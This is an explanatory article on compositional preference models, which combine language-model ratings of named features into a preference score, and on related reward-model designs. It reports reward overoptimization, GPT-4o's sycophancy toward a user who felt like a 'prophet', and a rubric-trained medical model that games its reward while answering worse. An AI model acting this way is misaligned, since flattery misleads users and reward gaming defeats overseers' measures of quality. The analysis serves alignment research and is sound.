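# Compositional preference models: predicting preferences from language-model ratings of named features

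## What is a compositional preference model, and what is it meant to improve on?

A compositional preference model scores a language model's responses by how much people would prefer them. A language model first rates each response on a fixed list of named features, such as factual accuracy or level of detail, and a small statistical formula then combines the ratings into one number. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design to replace the usual kind of preference model, in which a single large neural network reads the response and outputs a score directly.

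### Preference pairs and scalar reward models

Developers of AI assistants want responses that people find good, but nobody has a formula for "good". Most people can say which of two responses they like better, so developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one the judge preferred. The judges are typically crowdworkers, and sometimes other AI models. Papers in this literature often use HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic.

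A label records who won, but not by how much, while a system that has to rank new responses needs a number for each of them. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two responses. Then, in the form given by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probability that a judge prefers A is

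P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change the predictions, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

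A scalar reward model is a language model that engineers have fine-tuned to supply these scores. They add a small layer to a pretrained network to turn its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. For each preference pair, the network scores both responses, and the formula converts the gap into a probability that the preferred response wins. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the negative logarithm of that probability. This penalty is about 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Most practitioners go through the data only once, because more passes risk overfitting. Go and colleagues call this model the "standard PM", for preference model.

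The scores have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an assistant model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Best-of-n sampling involves no further training: the assistant writes n responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Experimenters like best-of-n because it avoids the many design choices of reinforcement learning. The only setting is n, and raising it increases selection, from none at n = 1 to a good deal at n = 256.

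### What goes wrong with a single learned score

Suppose a call centre pays its staff to keep calls short. At first they drop the small talk, and customers are happier. Then they start hanging up on anyone with a difficult problem, so calls keep getting shorter while the service gets worse. This is overoptimization, which means pushing a score up past the point where true quality stops improving. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

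Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized assistant gets better at earning reward on both old and new prompts, but the reward only approximates what people want. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident answers that score well without helping anyone. A more alarming example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. When one user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model agreed. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it rewards supportiveness too much relative to accuracy.

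The size of the effect is hard to measure with human judges because they are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human preferences and trained smaller "proxy" models on its labels. They then selected responses by proxy score and measured how the gold score changed. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd). Here d measures how far selection has moved the responses from the assistant's ordinary output (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. As d increases, the gold score traces a parabola, rising to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses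 the same set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion.

One of Go and colleagues' two complaints about scalar reward models stems from overoptimization. A network with billions of parameters can fit any pattern that distinguishes preferred from rejected responses in its training pairs, including coincidental ones. If the preferred responses in the sample tended to be longer, the model may reward length itself. An assistant optimized against such a model will learn to exploit these coincidental patterns.

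Another complaint about standard preference models is that a single score doesn't show why one response is preferred. Helpfulness combines several qualities, so a developer who sees one response score 2.3 and another 1.1 cannot tell whether the difference came from accuracy, tone or flattery. If it came from flattery, the developer has no obvious place to intervene.

Both complaints persist. *CDRRM* (2026) still faults scalar models for "inherent opacity", and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites evidence that they are brittle predictors of the quality of the assistants trained on them, though both papers are proposing alternatives to scalar models. Scalar models are still widely used. *RRC* (2026) lists them as one of the two mainstream types of reward model, along with generative models, which write out an evaluation in words.

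### The compositional alternative

In an invented example, someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A is short and correct, while response B is long, thorough and wrong. A language model, here called the rater, reads each response and rates it from 1 to 10 on three features. A gets 9 for factuality, 4 for detail and 8 for readability, while B gets 3, 9 and 8. The aggregator, a small formula with one weight per feature, then combines the ratings into a total. Its builders have already fitted the weights to preference pairs. If the weights are 2 for factuality, 1 for detail and 0.5 for readability, A totals 26 and B totals 19. A's seven-point lead comes from gaining 12 points on factuality and losing 5 on detail, with no difference on readability. A developer who thinks detail counts for too much can find its weight and dispute it.

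The design is meant to address both complaints. The reasons for a score are visible because the score is calculated from them. Accidental patterns should have less influence, because the people who choose the features decide in advance which properties of a response may count, and because few parameters are fitted to the preference pairs. In the experiments of Go and colleagues, the scalar model had three billion parameters and the aggregator had fourteen weights. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the rater is itself a network with billions of parameters. Those parameters are not adjusted to the preference pairs, but a response that the rater wrongly rates as accurate still gets credit for accuracy.

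Combining scores in a weighted sum has since become common. Many developers now have a language model grade responses against a rubric, a list of written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion.

### Where the idea comes from

The method of predicting named properties first, and then predicting the answer from them, is older than language models of this kind. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave it its modern form. One of the paper's networks graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays. It first estimated ten clinical properties, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then computed the grade from those estimates alone. A radiologist who noticed that a supposed bone spur was only a flaw in the image could correct that value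 and see the grade change. Another network identified birds by first estimating 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

Earlier systems of this sort had been less accurate than networks trained end to end, and interpretability had come to seem like something that required giving up accuracy. Koh and colleagues found little loss. Their best bottleneck models did slightly better than a standard network on the x-rays (an average error of 0.418 against 0.441) and somewhat worse on the birds, where they misidentified 19.9% against 17.5%. They also stated that correcting a concept is only meaningful if the network's version of that concept matches the real one. The same condition applies to preference models, where a developer can learn about factuality from the weight on "factuality" only if the rater can recognize it.

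The two methods are similar, but Go and colleagues do not cite this work, so any influence is undocumented. One practical difference is that Koh and colleagues needed training images in which someone had already labeled the concepts, whereas a modern language model can rate a response for readability from a written request alone, so adding a new feature takes very little work.

More closely related work appeared in the autumn of 2023, at almost the same time as the compositional model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied which qualities of a response predict human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, judging which had more of each of 23 features, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these judgments. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about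 as accurate as a scalar model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, which had reached about 72% in earlier work.

One of the most predictive features was agreement with the user's beliefs. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later found that preferred responses in three preference datasets were only somewhat more validating on average, often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

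Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used a similar method in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), but with people doing the rating. One group of crowdworkers marked responses for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group gave the same responses an overall quality score from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a linear model to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten had some effect. Refusing to answer lowered the score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

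This result supports the complaint that an overall score conceals what went into it. But it also means that a compositional preference model whose aggregator is fitted to such scores will learn to treat factual errors as lightly as the crowdworkers did. Tomasz Korbak, one of the method's inventors, acknowledges this problem in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He writes that the weights still come from human judgments, and that humans make errors and sometimes favour an authoritative response over a factual one.

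### Splitting a hard judgment into easier ones

Compositional preference models are also meant to help with scalable oversight, the problem of judging the work of an AI system that is more capable than its judges. This aim appears in the title of a 2023 version of the paper, *Compositional preference models for alignment with scalable oversight*. Several proposals would have AI systems help by breaking the task down, and Go and colleagues present their method as a simple case of this divide-and-conquer strategy. It breaks the hard question "Is this response preferable?" into questions such as "Is it easy to read?" and "Is it informative?", which are easier for a language model to answer and whose answers are easier for a person to check.

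Korbak's post adds that a rater with aims of its own should find it harder to steer the final result, because it scores each feature in a separate session, without seeing the other ratings or knowing how they will be used. The post also suggests repeating the decomposition, so that a question about a long response becomes many small questions about single claims.

The method currently breaks the judgment down only once, into features that people choose by hand. The hardest part of the judgment may just move into one of the feature questions. For example, "Is it factually correct?" is meant to be one of the easier questions, but it is hard to answer for a response at the edge of human knowledge.

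### Is it really compositional?

The first commenter quoted under Korbak's post called the idea novel and interesting but objected that this "is not what 'compositional' means". In formal semantics, the branch of linguistics the word comes from, a language is compositional if the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. The logician Richard Montague developed the standard mathematical account. Features are not parts in this sense. Readability, for example, is an aspect of the whole response rather than of any particular sentence.

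Korbak granted that he was using the word "compositional" informally, in a sense close to what he had earlier called "trivial" compositionality. He maintained that it still had some likeness to Montague's account, since the total score is a sum of scores for separate attributes. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) distinguishes trivial from non-trivial compositionality. "Blue circle" is trivially compositional, because blue circles are just the things that are both blue and circles. "Good cook" is not trivially compositional, because a good cook need not be a good person, and "good" means something different in "good climber".

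The quibble over the word reflects a real limit of weighted sums, in which each feature contributes independently of the others. The carpet advice in response B earned its full nine points for detail even though the details were wrong, but a reader might reasonably think detailed wrong advice is worse than vague wrong advice. If so, the effect of detail depends on whether the advice is right, much as the meaning of "good" in "good cook" depends on "cook", and a plain weighted sum of separate ratings can't express that dependence.

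## How do feature ratings become one preference score?

Go and colleagues combine the ratings with a formula simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator. Most of the judgment happens earlier, when people choose the features and the language model rates the response on each one.

### The features and the prompt

The rater judges thirteen features on the list. A program measures a fourteenth, the length of the response, by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Go and colleagues used the same list for two collections of preference pairs, HH-RLHF and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), whose pairs are replies to Reddit posts. They included length because it helped on SHP. The last column below gives the regression weights for HH-RLHF with GPT-3.5 as the rater.

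| Feature | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 10 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | not helpful | very helpful | 0.246 |
| Enough detail | too little detail | very detailed | 0.235 |
| Factuality | egregiously incorrect | fully correct | 0.187 |
| Readability | very difficult to read | very easy to read | 0.184 |
| Length | (token count) | (token count) | 0.101 |
| Specificity | too vague | very specific | 0.094 |
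| Biased | very biased | not biased at all | 0.086 |
| Relevance | off-topic | very relevant | 0.071 |
| Easy to understand | very difficult | very easy | 0.069 |
| Fails to consider context | ignores the context | takes it into account | 0.043 |
| Too long | too long | not too long | 0.016 |
| Repetitive | very repetitive | not repetitive | 0.014 |
| Intent | misunderstands the user | understands perfectly | −0.008 |
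| Fails to consider individual preferences | ignores them | takes them into account | −0.056 |

Five of the features have names that sound like faults, such as "biased" and "too long", but the prompts define their scales so that 10 is always the good end. A positive weight on "biased" therefore rewards a response for being unbiased, which is easy to get backwards. The rater could also get it backwards, because the question in the prompt is whether the response is biased, but a high score means that it isn't.

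All thirteen prompts come from one template. It presents the task as rating an AI assistant's reply in a conversation with a human, and asks the rater to judge one feature, such as whether the reply is factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 10. It then explains the two ends of the scale and gives the conversation and the reply. The rater must answer with only a number. For SHP, the template mentions a Reddit post instead of a conversation. The feature descriptions stay the same, so even on HH-RLHF the rater has to decide whether a reply is helpful for "the original poster", although that dataset contains conversations rather than posts.

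Go and colleagues tried two raters, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with three billion parameters. Both are now long out of date. They also used Flan-T5-XL as the starting point for their scalar reward model, so that they could compare the two methods on the same network. They did not train either rater for the task, and they always took each rater's most likely answer, which removes the usual randomness in a language model's output.

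The language model rates each feature of a response in a fresh context, which takes thirteen calls per response. Korbak argues that this makes the total harder to game, but a more ordinary reason is that it reduces the halo effect. Psychologists have used that term since the 1920s for a bias in human graders, such as when a teacher who likes an essay overall marks it up on everything, even spelling. Language models show it too. Sunkavalli (2026) audited twelve models as essay graders in *LLM Judges as Raters* and found that sub-scores given in a single call share a common impression. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. In the main experiments of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models judge one criterion at a time for the same reason.

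### From ratings to a score

A rating of 7 can mean different things on different features. If nearly every response gets 8 or 9 for readability, a 7 is poor, but if most responses get 3 for detail, a 7 is excellent. Token counts aren't on the ten-point scale at all. So Go and colleagues standardize every feature. From the raw value s_c of feature c they subtract its average m_c over the training data, and they divide the result by its standard deviation d_c, a measure of how widely the values spread:

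r_c = (s_c − m_c) / d_c.

A standardized rating of 0 is average, and a rating of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

For a preference pair, they subtract the standardized ratings of response B from those of response A, feature by feature, which leaves fourteen differences. The aggregator multiplies each difference by the feature's weight λ_c, adds up the products, and passes the total D through the logistic function:

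D = Σ λ_c × (r_c(A) − r_c(B))

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−D).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a restriction. A scalar reward model can give a response any strength that its network can compute from the text. Here the strength of a response y has to be a weighted sum of its ratings:

S(y) = Σ λ_c × r_c(y).

S(y) is also the score of a single response, which best-of-n sampling needs. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, credits this restriction to Springall in 1973 and mentions a later study that used roughness and sharpness to explain which of two sounds people found more unpleasant.

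The regression finds the weights by the same principle as the training of a scalar model: it looks for values that give high probability to the choices people actually made. The difference is that only fourteen numbers can move. Go and colleagues also add a charge for large weights, known as regularization, so that the regression minimizes

−Σ log P(winner beats loser) + α × (size of the weights),

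where the first sum runs over the training pairs. With L1 regularization, the size is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and this tends to push the weights of weak features to exactly zero. With L2 it is the sum of their squares, which shrinks large weights but rarely removes a feature. The charge is another reason to standardize. Token counts run to large numbers, so a weight on the raw count would be tiny and would escape the charge almost entirely.

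Go and colleagues used 5-fold cross-validation to choose between L1 and L2 penalties and to set the strength α. They split the training pairs into five parts, fitted the weights on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. They then kept the setting with the best average result. Their stated aim was to select only the most important features, but none of the fourteen weights in the table is exactly zero, so in that case the penalty made weights smaller without removing any features.

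The weight on helpfulness is 0.246, so if A is one standard deviation more helpful than B and they tie on everything else, D is 0.246 and A has a 56% chance of being preferred. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French site for comparing chatbots, uses nearly the same kind of coefficient, except that one unit is a standard deviation of the difference between two responses. It describes each coefficient as an association with the vote. The same caution applies here, because a feature can get a weight by being correlated with something else that people like.

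Standardizing also helps with a problem that *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes in rubric-based rewards. The gap between a judge's scores for responses that meet a criterion and those that don't may be large for one criterion and small for another. The criterion with the larger gap then has more effect on the total score, even if both have the same weight. Dividing by the standard deviation evens out the spread over the training data, but not necessarily within a particular set of candidate answers. For example, if sixteen candidates are all equally readable, the weight on readability has no effect on which one wins.

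### Why there is no constant term

This regression doesn't need a constant. As in any Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to every response's score changes no prediction. Cattelan notes that an intercept can't be identified in such a regression because only differences enter the formula. The averages m_c cancel out of D for the same reason. They only set the zero point of S(y), so that a response with average ratings on every feature scores zero.

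One could instead add a constant to D itself, which would give A an advantage just for being listed first. Such a term makes sense in sport, where the home team has an advantage. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) puts home advantage in the same class as position bias in search results, since both are properties of the comparison and not of the things compared. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin include such a constant in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026). Their language model reads two texts in one prompt and may favour whichever comes first.

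In the method of Go and colleagues, the rater rates each response separately, and which response is called A is arbitrary. Without a constant term in the regression, two responses with identical ratings get 50% each, and swapping the names A and B turns a probability of 72% into 28%. Adding a constant could do harm if a dataset always listed the preferred response first, because the regression could then predict every label by making the constant very large, without learning anything about the features.

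### A worked example

Go and colleagues published GPT-3.5's ratings for several responses to HH-RLHF prompts. In one prompt, a user asks, "What things can I create with java programming?" The longer response describes Java as a programming language for creating applications that run on a computer, and the shorter one is the single word "Robots". The table shows the multiplication for the published ratings, which are already standardized.

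| Feature | Longer response | "Robots" | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |
| Fails to consider context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

The contributions add up to about 0.93, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 0.72 that a person prefers the longer response. Scoring each response separately gives 1.02 for the longer one and 0.09 for "Robots", which is the same difference. Factuality contributes almost half of it. Context has the largest difference in ratings but adds little because its weight is small.

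These sums are partial because the published example omits nine of the fourteen features. The omitted features have small weights, whose absolute values total 0.515. To reverse the result, they would have to favour "Robots" by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. They more likely widen the gap, since a one-word answer is short and not very specific.

One can recover some of the raw ratings from the published values. The factuality values are separated by steps of 0.282 and range from −0.851 to 1.690, a span of nine steps. Raw ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so the lowest value must stand for a 1 and the highest for a 10. GPT-3.5 therefore gave the longer response 10 for factuality and "Robots" 2. The steps for detail are larger, at 0.494, which means that GPT-3.5 spread its detail ratings less widely than its factuality ratings.

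An extra raw point of detail on the rater's scale adds 0.494 × 0.235, or 0.116, to a response's score. An extra raw point of factuality adds 0.282 × 0.187, or 0.053. One point of detail therefore makes up for two lost points of factuality, even though the two features have similar weights.

### What a weighted sum assumes

That exchange rate is the same for every prompt. The weight on detail is 0.235 whether someone asks for the capital of Peru and wants one word or asks how to appeal a tax bill and wants a page. An interaction term would help, because it lets a feature count for more under some conditions. Facts about the prompt can't simply be added as features, because both responses answer the same prompt and the facts would cancel out. Cattelan gives an example in which 303 students in Vienna chose between pairs of foreign universities. A student's age alone cancels out in the same way,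 but the model can include the combination of a student who knows French and a university in Paris, and that combination had a clear positive effect. The aggregator of Go and colleagues has no interaction terms.

The rater can partly correct for this because it sees the user's prompt. A sensible rater would rate "Lima" as detailed enough to be helpful. But the rating prompt defines a 10 as "very detailed", which favors a lower score.

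A weighted sum also treats every step on a feature's scale alike, so going from 2 to 3 for readability counts as much as going from 9 to 10. It can't represent an ideal amount of a feature, beyond which more is worse. Length has a positive weight, so each extra token raises the score a little, however long the response already is. The "too long" feature counteracts this most directly, but its weight is only 0.016.

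The assumption with the most serious consequences is that strengths offset weaknesses. In an invented case, someone asks how hot chicken has to be inside before it is safe to eat. Response A is "74 °C". Response B is a friendly, well-organized paragraph about meat thermometers that recommends 50 °C, which is dangerous. Suppose that the rater notices the error and puts B two standard deviations below A on factuality, a gap of about seven raw points. B is two standard deviations ahead on detail and one ahead on readability, and they tie on everything else. With the GPT-3.5 weights, B's lead is

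(2 × 0.235) + (1 × 0.184) − (2 × 0.187) = 0.28.

The model gives B a 57% chance of being preferred. Best-of-n sampling makes this worse because it keeps whichever response has the highest score, so it would pick B every time. The rater correctly caught the error in B, but the model gives factuality too little weight. A would win only if that weight were above 0.327.

The general helpfulness rating can correct this if the rater recognizes the danger and marks B down for helpfulness too. A gap of a little over one standard deviation on that feature would put A ahead. But the rater would then be the one judging that detailed advice is worthless when it is wrong, and that judgment would no longer be visible in the weights.

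No feature in the list can act as a veto. In principle, a very large weight could come close, because ratings stop at 10, which limits how much the other features can compensate. But the weights come from people's choices, and a regression will produce such a weight only if people consistently reject false answers whatever their other merits. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues did not consistently reject them.

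*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what happens when an assistant is trained to maximise a sum of scores. Its rewards come from rubrics with yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, so they are not strictly compositional preference models, but they combine scores in the same way. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Training a four-billion-parameter model on these rewards raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

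The researchers then kept the same criteria and changed only how they combined them. Grouping criteria so that a response earned credit only if it met the whole group recovered a third of the loss. Their full method also specifies a failure for each group that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model. In creative and other writing tasks, however, judges who saw no rubric strongly preferred the model trained on the plain sum. Compensation seems to be most dangerous where a response must get one particular thing right.

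A more direct remedy is to build in the veto, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does. It computes a weighted sum, then multiplies it by zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Somebody has to decide which criteria are essential, whereas Go and colleagues leave that kind of decision to the preference data.

### What overlapping features do to the weights

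Go and colleagues wanted features diverse enough to cover what people care about without too much overlap, but their list still overlaps a good deal. "Readability" and "easy to understand" are close to synonyms, specific responses tend to be detailed, and helpfulness covers most of the other features. On HH-RLHF, they found mostly positive correlations between the features.

If two features always received identical ratings, only the sum of their weights would affect the score. Weights of 0.25 and 0 would give exactly the same predictions as 0.125 and 0.125, or as 1.25 and −1. These splits would fit the preference data equally well, so the choice between them would depend on the regularization. L2 regularization would select the even split, because it has the smallest sum of squares, while L1 would penalize all splits without a negative weight equally. Real features are never exact duplicates,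 but the division of weight between near-duplicates still depends heavily on small chance variations in the sample. Their combined weight is much more reliable than either individual weight.

A weight measures what a feature adds once the other thirteen are known, so it can be negative even if people like the feature. With Flan-T5-XL as the rater, readability has a weight of −0.120 and ease of understanding a weight of 0.124. These nearly cancel, so a response that is one standard deviation better on both gains 0.004. The negative weight therefore doesn't show that people dislike readable responses. Likewise, the weight of −0.056 on individual preferences in the GPT-3.5 model doesn't mean that people object to having their preferences considered. The weight on helpfulness may already account for most of the benefit of considerate responses.

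Overlap between features limits what a developer can change by adjusting the weights. If a developer thinks detail counts for too much and sets its weight to zero, many of the same responses will still score higher for their specificity and length. If the developer removes the feature and refits the model, the weights on specificity and length will probably rise to compensate.

Overlap between features harms predictions much less than interpretation. When Go and colleagues used Flan-T5-XL and only six leading features to select responses, the language model Claude 2 preferred those responses to randomly chosen ones 75.4% of the time. With all fourteen features, it did so 74.2% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Go and colleagues suggest that overlap may explain the slight drop and that regularization kept it small.

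Some of the overlap between feature ratings is real, because careful writers tend to be both accurate and clear, and some comes from the rater. Arnaudo and colleagues call it "leakage" when a rating of one quality picks up another. To measure it, they generated 200 cover letters with planted qualities that were almost independent of one another, so a rating that tracked the wrong quality stood out. The two sources of overlap are harder to separate in HH-RLHF, which has no planted qualities.

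The published examples look like leakage. GPT-3.5 gave the answer "Robots" 2 out of 10 for factuality, although people do program robots in Java. Asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, an assistant replied "angel" and got 1. A full-length response that wrongly credited the *Mona Lisa* to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century got 5. GPT-3.5 seems to have rated short answers low on factuality because they lacked detail. If so, part of the 0.422 that factuality contributed in the Java example was a second reward for detail. Rating the features in separate contexts would not have prevented this, because each context still included the one-word answer.

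## How have other systems varied the design?

Other designers have varied four of Go and colleagues' choices. Go and colleagues' rater gives each feature a single score from 1 to 10, their aggregator is a weighted sum, the weights are the same for every prompt, and the result replaces a scalar reward model. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI system that keeps the weighted sum but changes the other three choices.

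The OpenAI team wanted to control when a chatbot refuses a request and how it words the refusal. Human annotators had been ranking replies for this purpose, but gaps in their instructions affected the rankings. On requests about self-harm, for example, some annotators favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Fixing such problems often meant collecting new labels, so the team wrote its policy as explicit rules and had a language model check replies against them. The policy has three kinds of proper response. A request for malware gets a hard refusal, which briefly apologizes and says the assistant can't help. A request for methods of self-harm gets a soft refusal, which is sympathetic and suggests professional help. Everything else gets an answer, including harmless requests that look dangerous, such as classifying a hateful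 text.

### What the rater returns

The rater in this system judges 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. For each proposition, the system uses the probability of "yes" as the feature, calculated from the probabilities the rater gives to the words "yes" and "no". A plainly judgmental reply might get 0.98 and a borderline one 0.5. Go and colleagues take only the rater's most likely answer, so they lose information about how sure the rater is.

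Five more features describe the reply as a whole: ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, or containing disallowed content. The system estimates the probability of each by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescales the five results so that they add up to one. Suppose an ideal refusal has to meet three conditions. If each has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.86. If one drops to 0.1, the product drops to 0.09, and perfect scores on the other two would raise it only to 0.1. The aggregator is still a weighted sum, but within this feature one failed condition acts almost like a veto. None of the fourteen features of Go and colleagues works this way. Counting both kinds of feature, the system uses 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests that deserve an answer.

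The method needs few human labels. Researchers marked by hand whether each proposition was true of 518 replies, then reworded the rater's prompts until its answers agreed well with their labels. These labels record facts about a reply, such as whether it contains an apology, not which reply people preferred. Go and colleagues instead fitted weights to people's preferences and never tuned their feature prompts on hand-labelled ratings.

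Yes-or-no questions suit rules about refusals better than they suit readability, which comes in degrees. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software that accepts yes-or-no criteria, ordered scales and unordered categories in the same rubric. They tested it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with Gemini 3 Flash as the rater. On factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, the rater matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four ordered scales, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time, but it was within one step of the reference in 85% to 93% of cases. A single yes-or-no criterion can't show that such questions are more reliable in general, and an error of one step matters little in a preference model unless the two responses are close.

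A system can use a rating scale and also keep the rater's uncertainty. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) ask a language model nine questions about a conversation between a user and an IT-help chatbot. Eight concern particular qualities, such as naturalness, conciseness and the choice of citations, and one concerns how satisfied the user would be. Most of the answers run from 1 to 4, and the system keeps the probability of every answer. It can therefore distinguish an even split between 1 and 4 from an even split between 2 and 3, although both average 2.5.

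*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the rater both responses at once. For each criterion, the rater passes or fails each response and picks the better one, and the system turns these judgments into a score between −1.25 and 1.25. On RubricBench, a test made of pairs whose surface features tend to mislead judges, the method picked the right response 82.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% when the rater scored each response separately. This small gain requires many more calls to the rater when there are many candidates. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 calls per criterion, while rating them separately takes 16. Reinforcement learning also usually needs a score for a single response rather than a comparison.

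*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts attribute ratings from a network's internal state instead of prompting a language model for them. The researchers froze an existing scalar reward model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and fitted a linear regression from its internal state to 19 attribute ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The ratings came from eight existing datasets. ArmoRM produces all 19 scores in a single pass through the network, whereas Go and colleagues need thirteen calls to a language model. But to add an attribute to ArmoRM, a developer has to find or collect responses rated for it, while a prompted rater needs only a sentence describing it.

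### How the ratings become a score

The Rule Based Rewards formula adds a weighted sum of the features to the score of an ordinary scalar reward model:

R_total = R_scalar + Σ w_i × φ_i,

where φ_i is the value of feature i and w_i is its weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to synthetic rankings. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four replies to order. If the prompt called for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one reply that supplied the forbidden content. Nobody had to say which was best, because the policy already settled the order. The fitting procedure then looked for weights that minimize the average, over all pairs of a better and a worse reply, of

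max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

This is a hinge loss. The penalty is zero if the better reply leads by at least one point, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. If the better reply scores 2.0, the penalty is 0.4 when the worse one scores 1.4 and 1.5 when the worse one scores 2.5. Because R_scalar is part of both totals, the weights only have to correct the mistakes of that scalar model. A team that replaces the model should refit the weights, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

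Weights of this kind reflect a written policy, whereas those of Go and colleagues reflect what crowdworkers tended to choose. If crowdworkers are too forgiving of some fault, their leniency doesn't affect a formula based on the policy. But that formula also omits anything people value that the policy's writers forgot.

The team, which had already decided on the ranking, also tried choosing the weights by hand. It gave an ideal reply 1, a flawed but acceptable one 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3 and disallowed content −1. In a second trial it multiplied these weights by ten. Among medium-sized assistants, the one trained with fitted weights answered 93.7% of harmless requests, compared with 90.3% and 87.7% for the hand-set versions, which were slightly safer. The wording of refusals differed more, with 76.7% of hard refusals having the ideal form under fitted weights, compared with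 67.5% under the larger hand-set weights and 2.9% under the smaller ones. The hand-set versions used only the five overall classes, so they differed from the fitted version in features as well as weights.

Hashemi and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. It passes the answer probabilities through two hidden layers, each with between 10 and 100 units, and predicts how a particular human judge would answer. The network adds parameters specific to that judge to those that all judges share, because judges may care mostly about different things, such as citations or brevity, and some hardly ever give a 4. The researchers trained it on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to 250 synthetic conversations. For the main test, 13 of the annotators held and rated 223 real conversations.

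On the satisfaction scale from 1 to 4, the network's root-mean-square error on the real conversations was 0.422. The uncalibrated baseline, which is the language model's probability-weighted average answer to the satisfaction question, had an error of 0.901, worse than the 0.82 from guessing the average training score every time. On held-out synthetic conversations, the errors were 0.396 for the network and 0.856 for the baseline. Correcting the satisfaction question alone reduced the error on real conversations only to 0.784, so most of the improvement came from adding the other eight, more detailed questions. Without the judge-specific parameters, the full network's error rose to 0.601.

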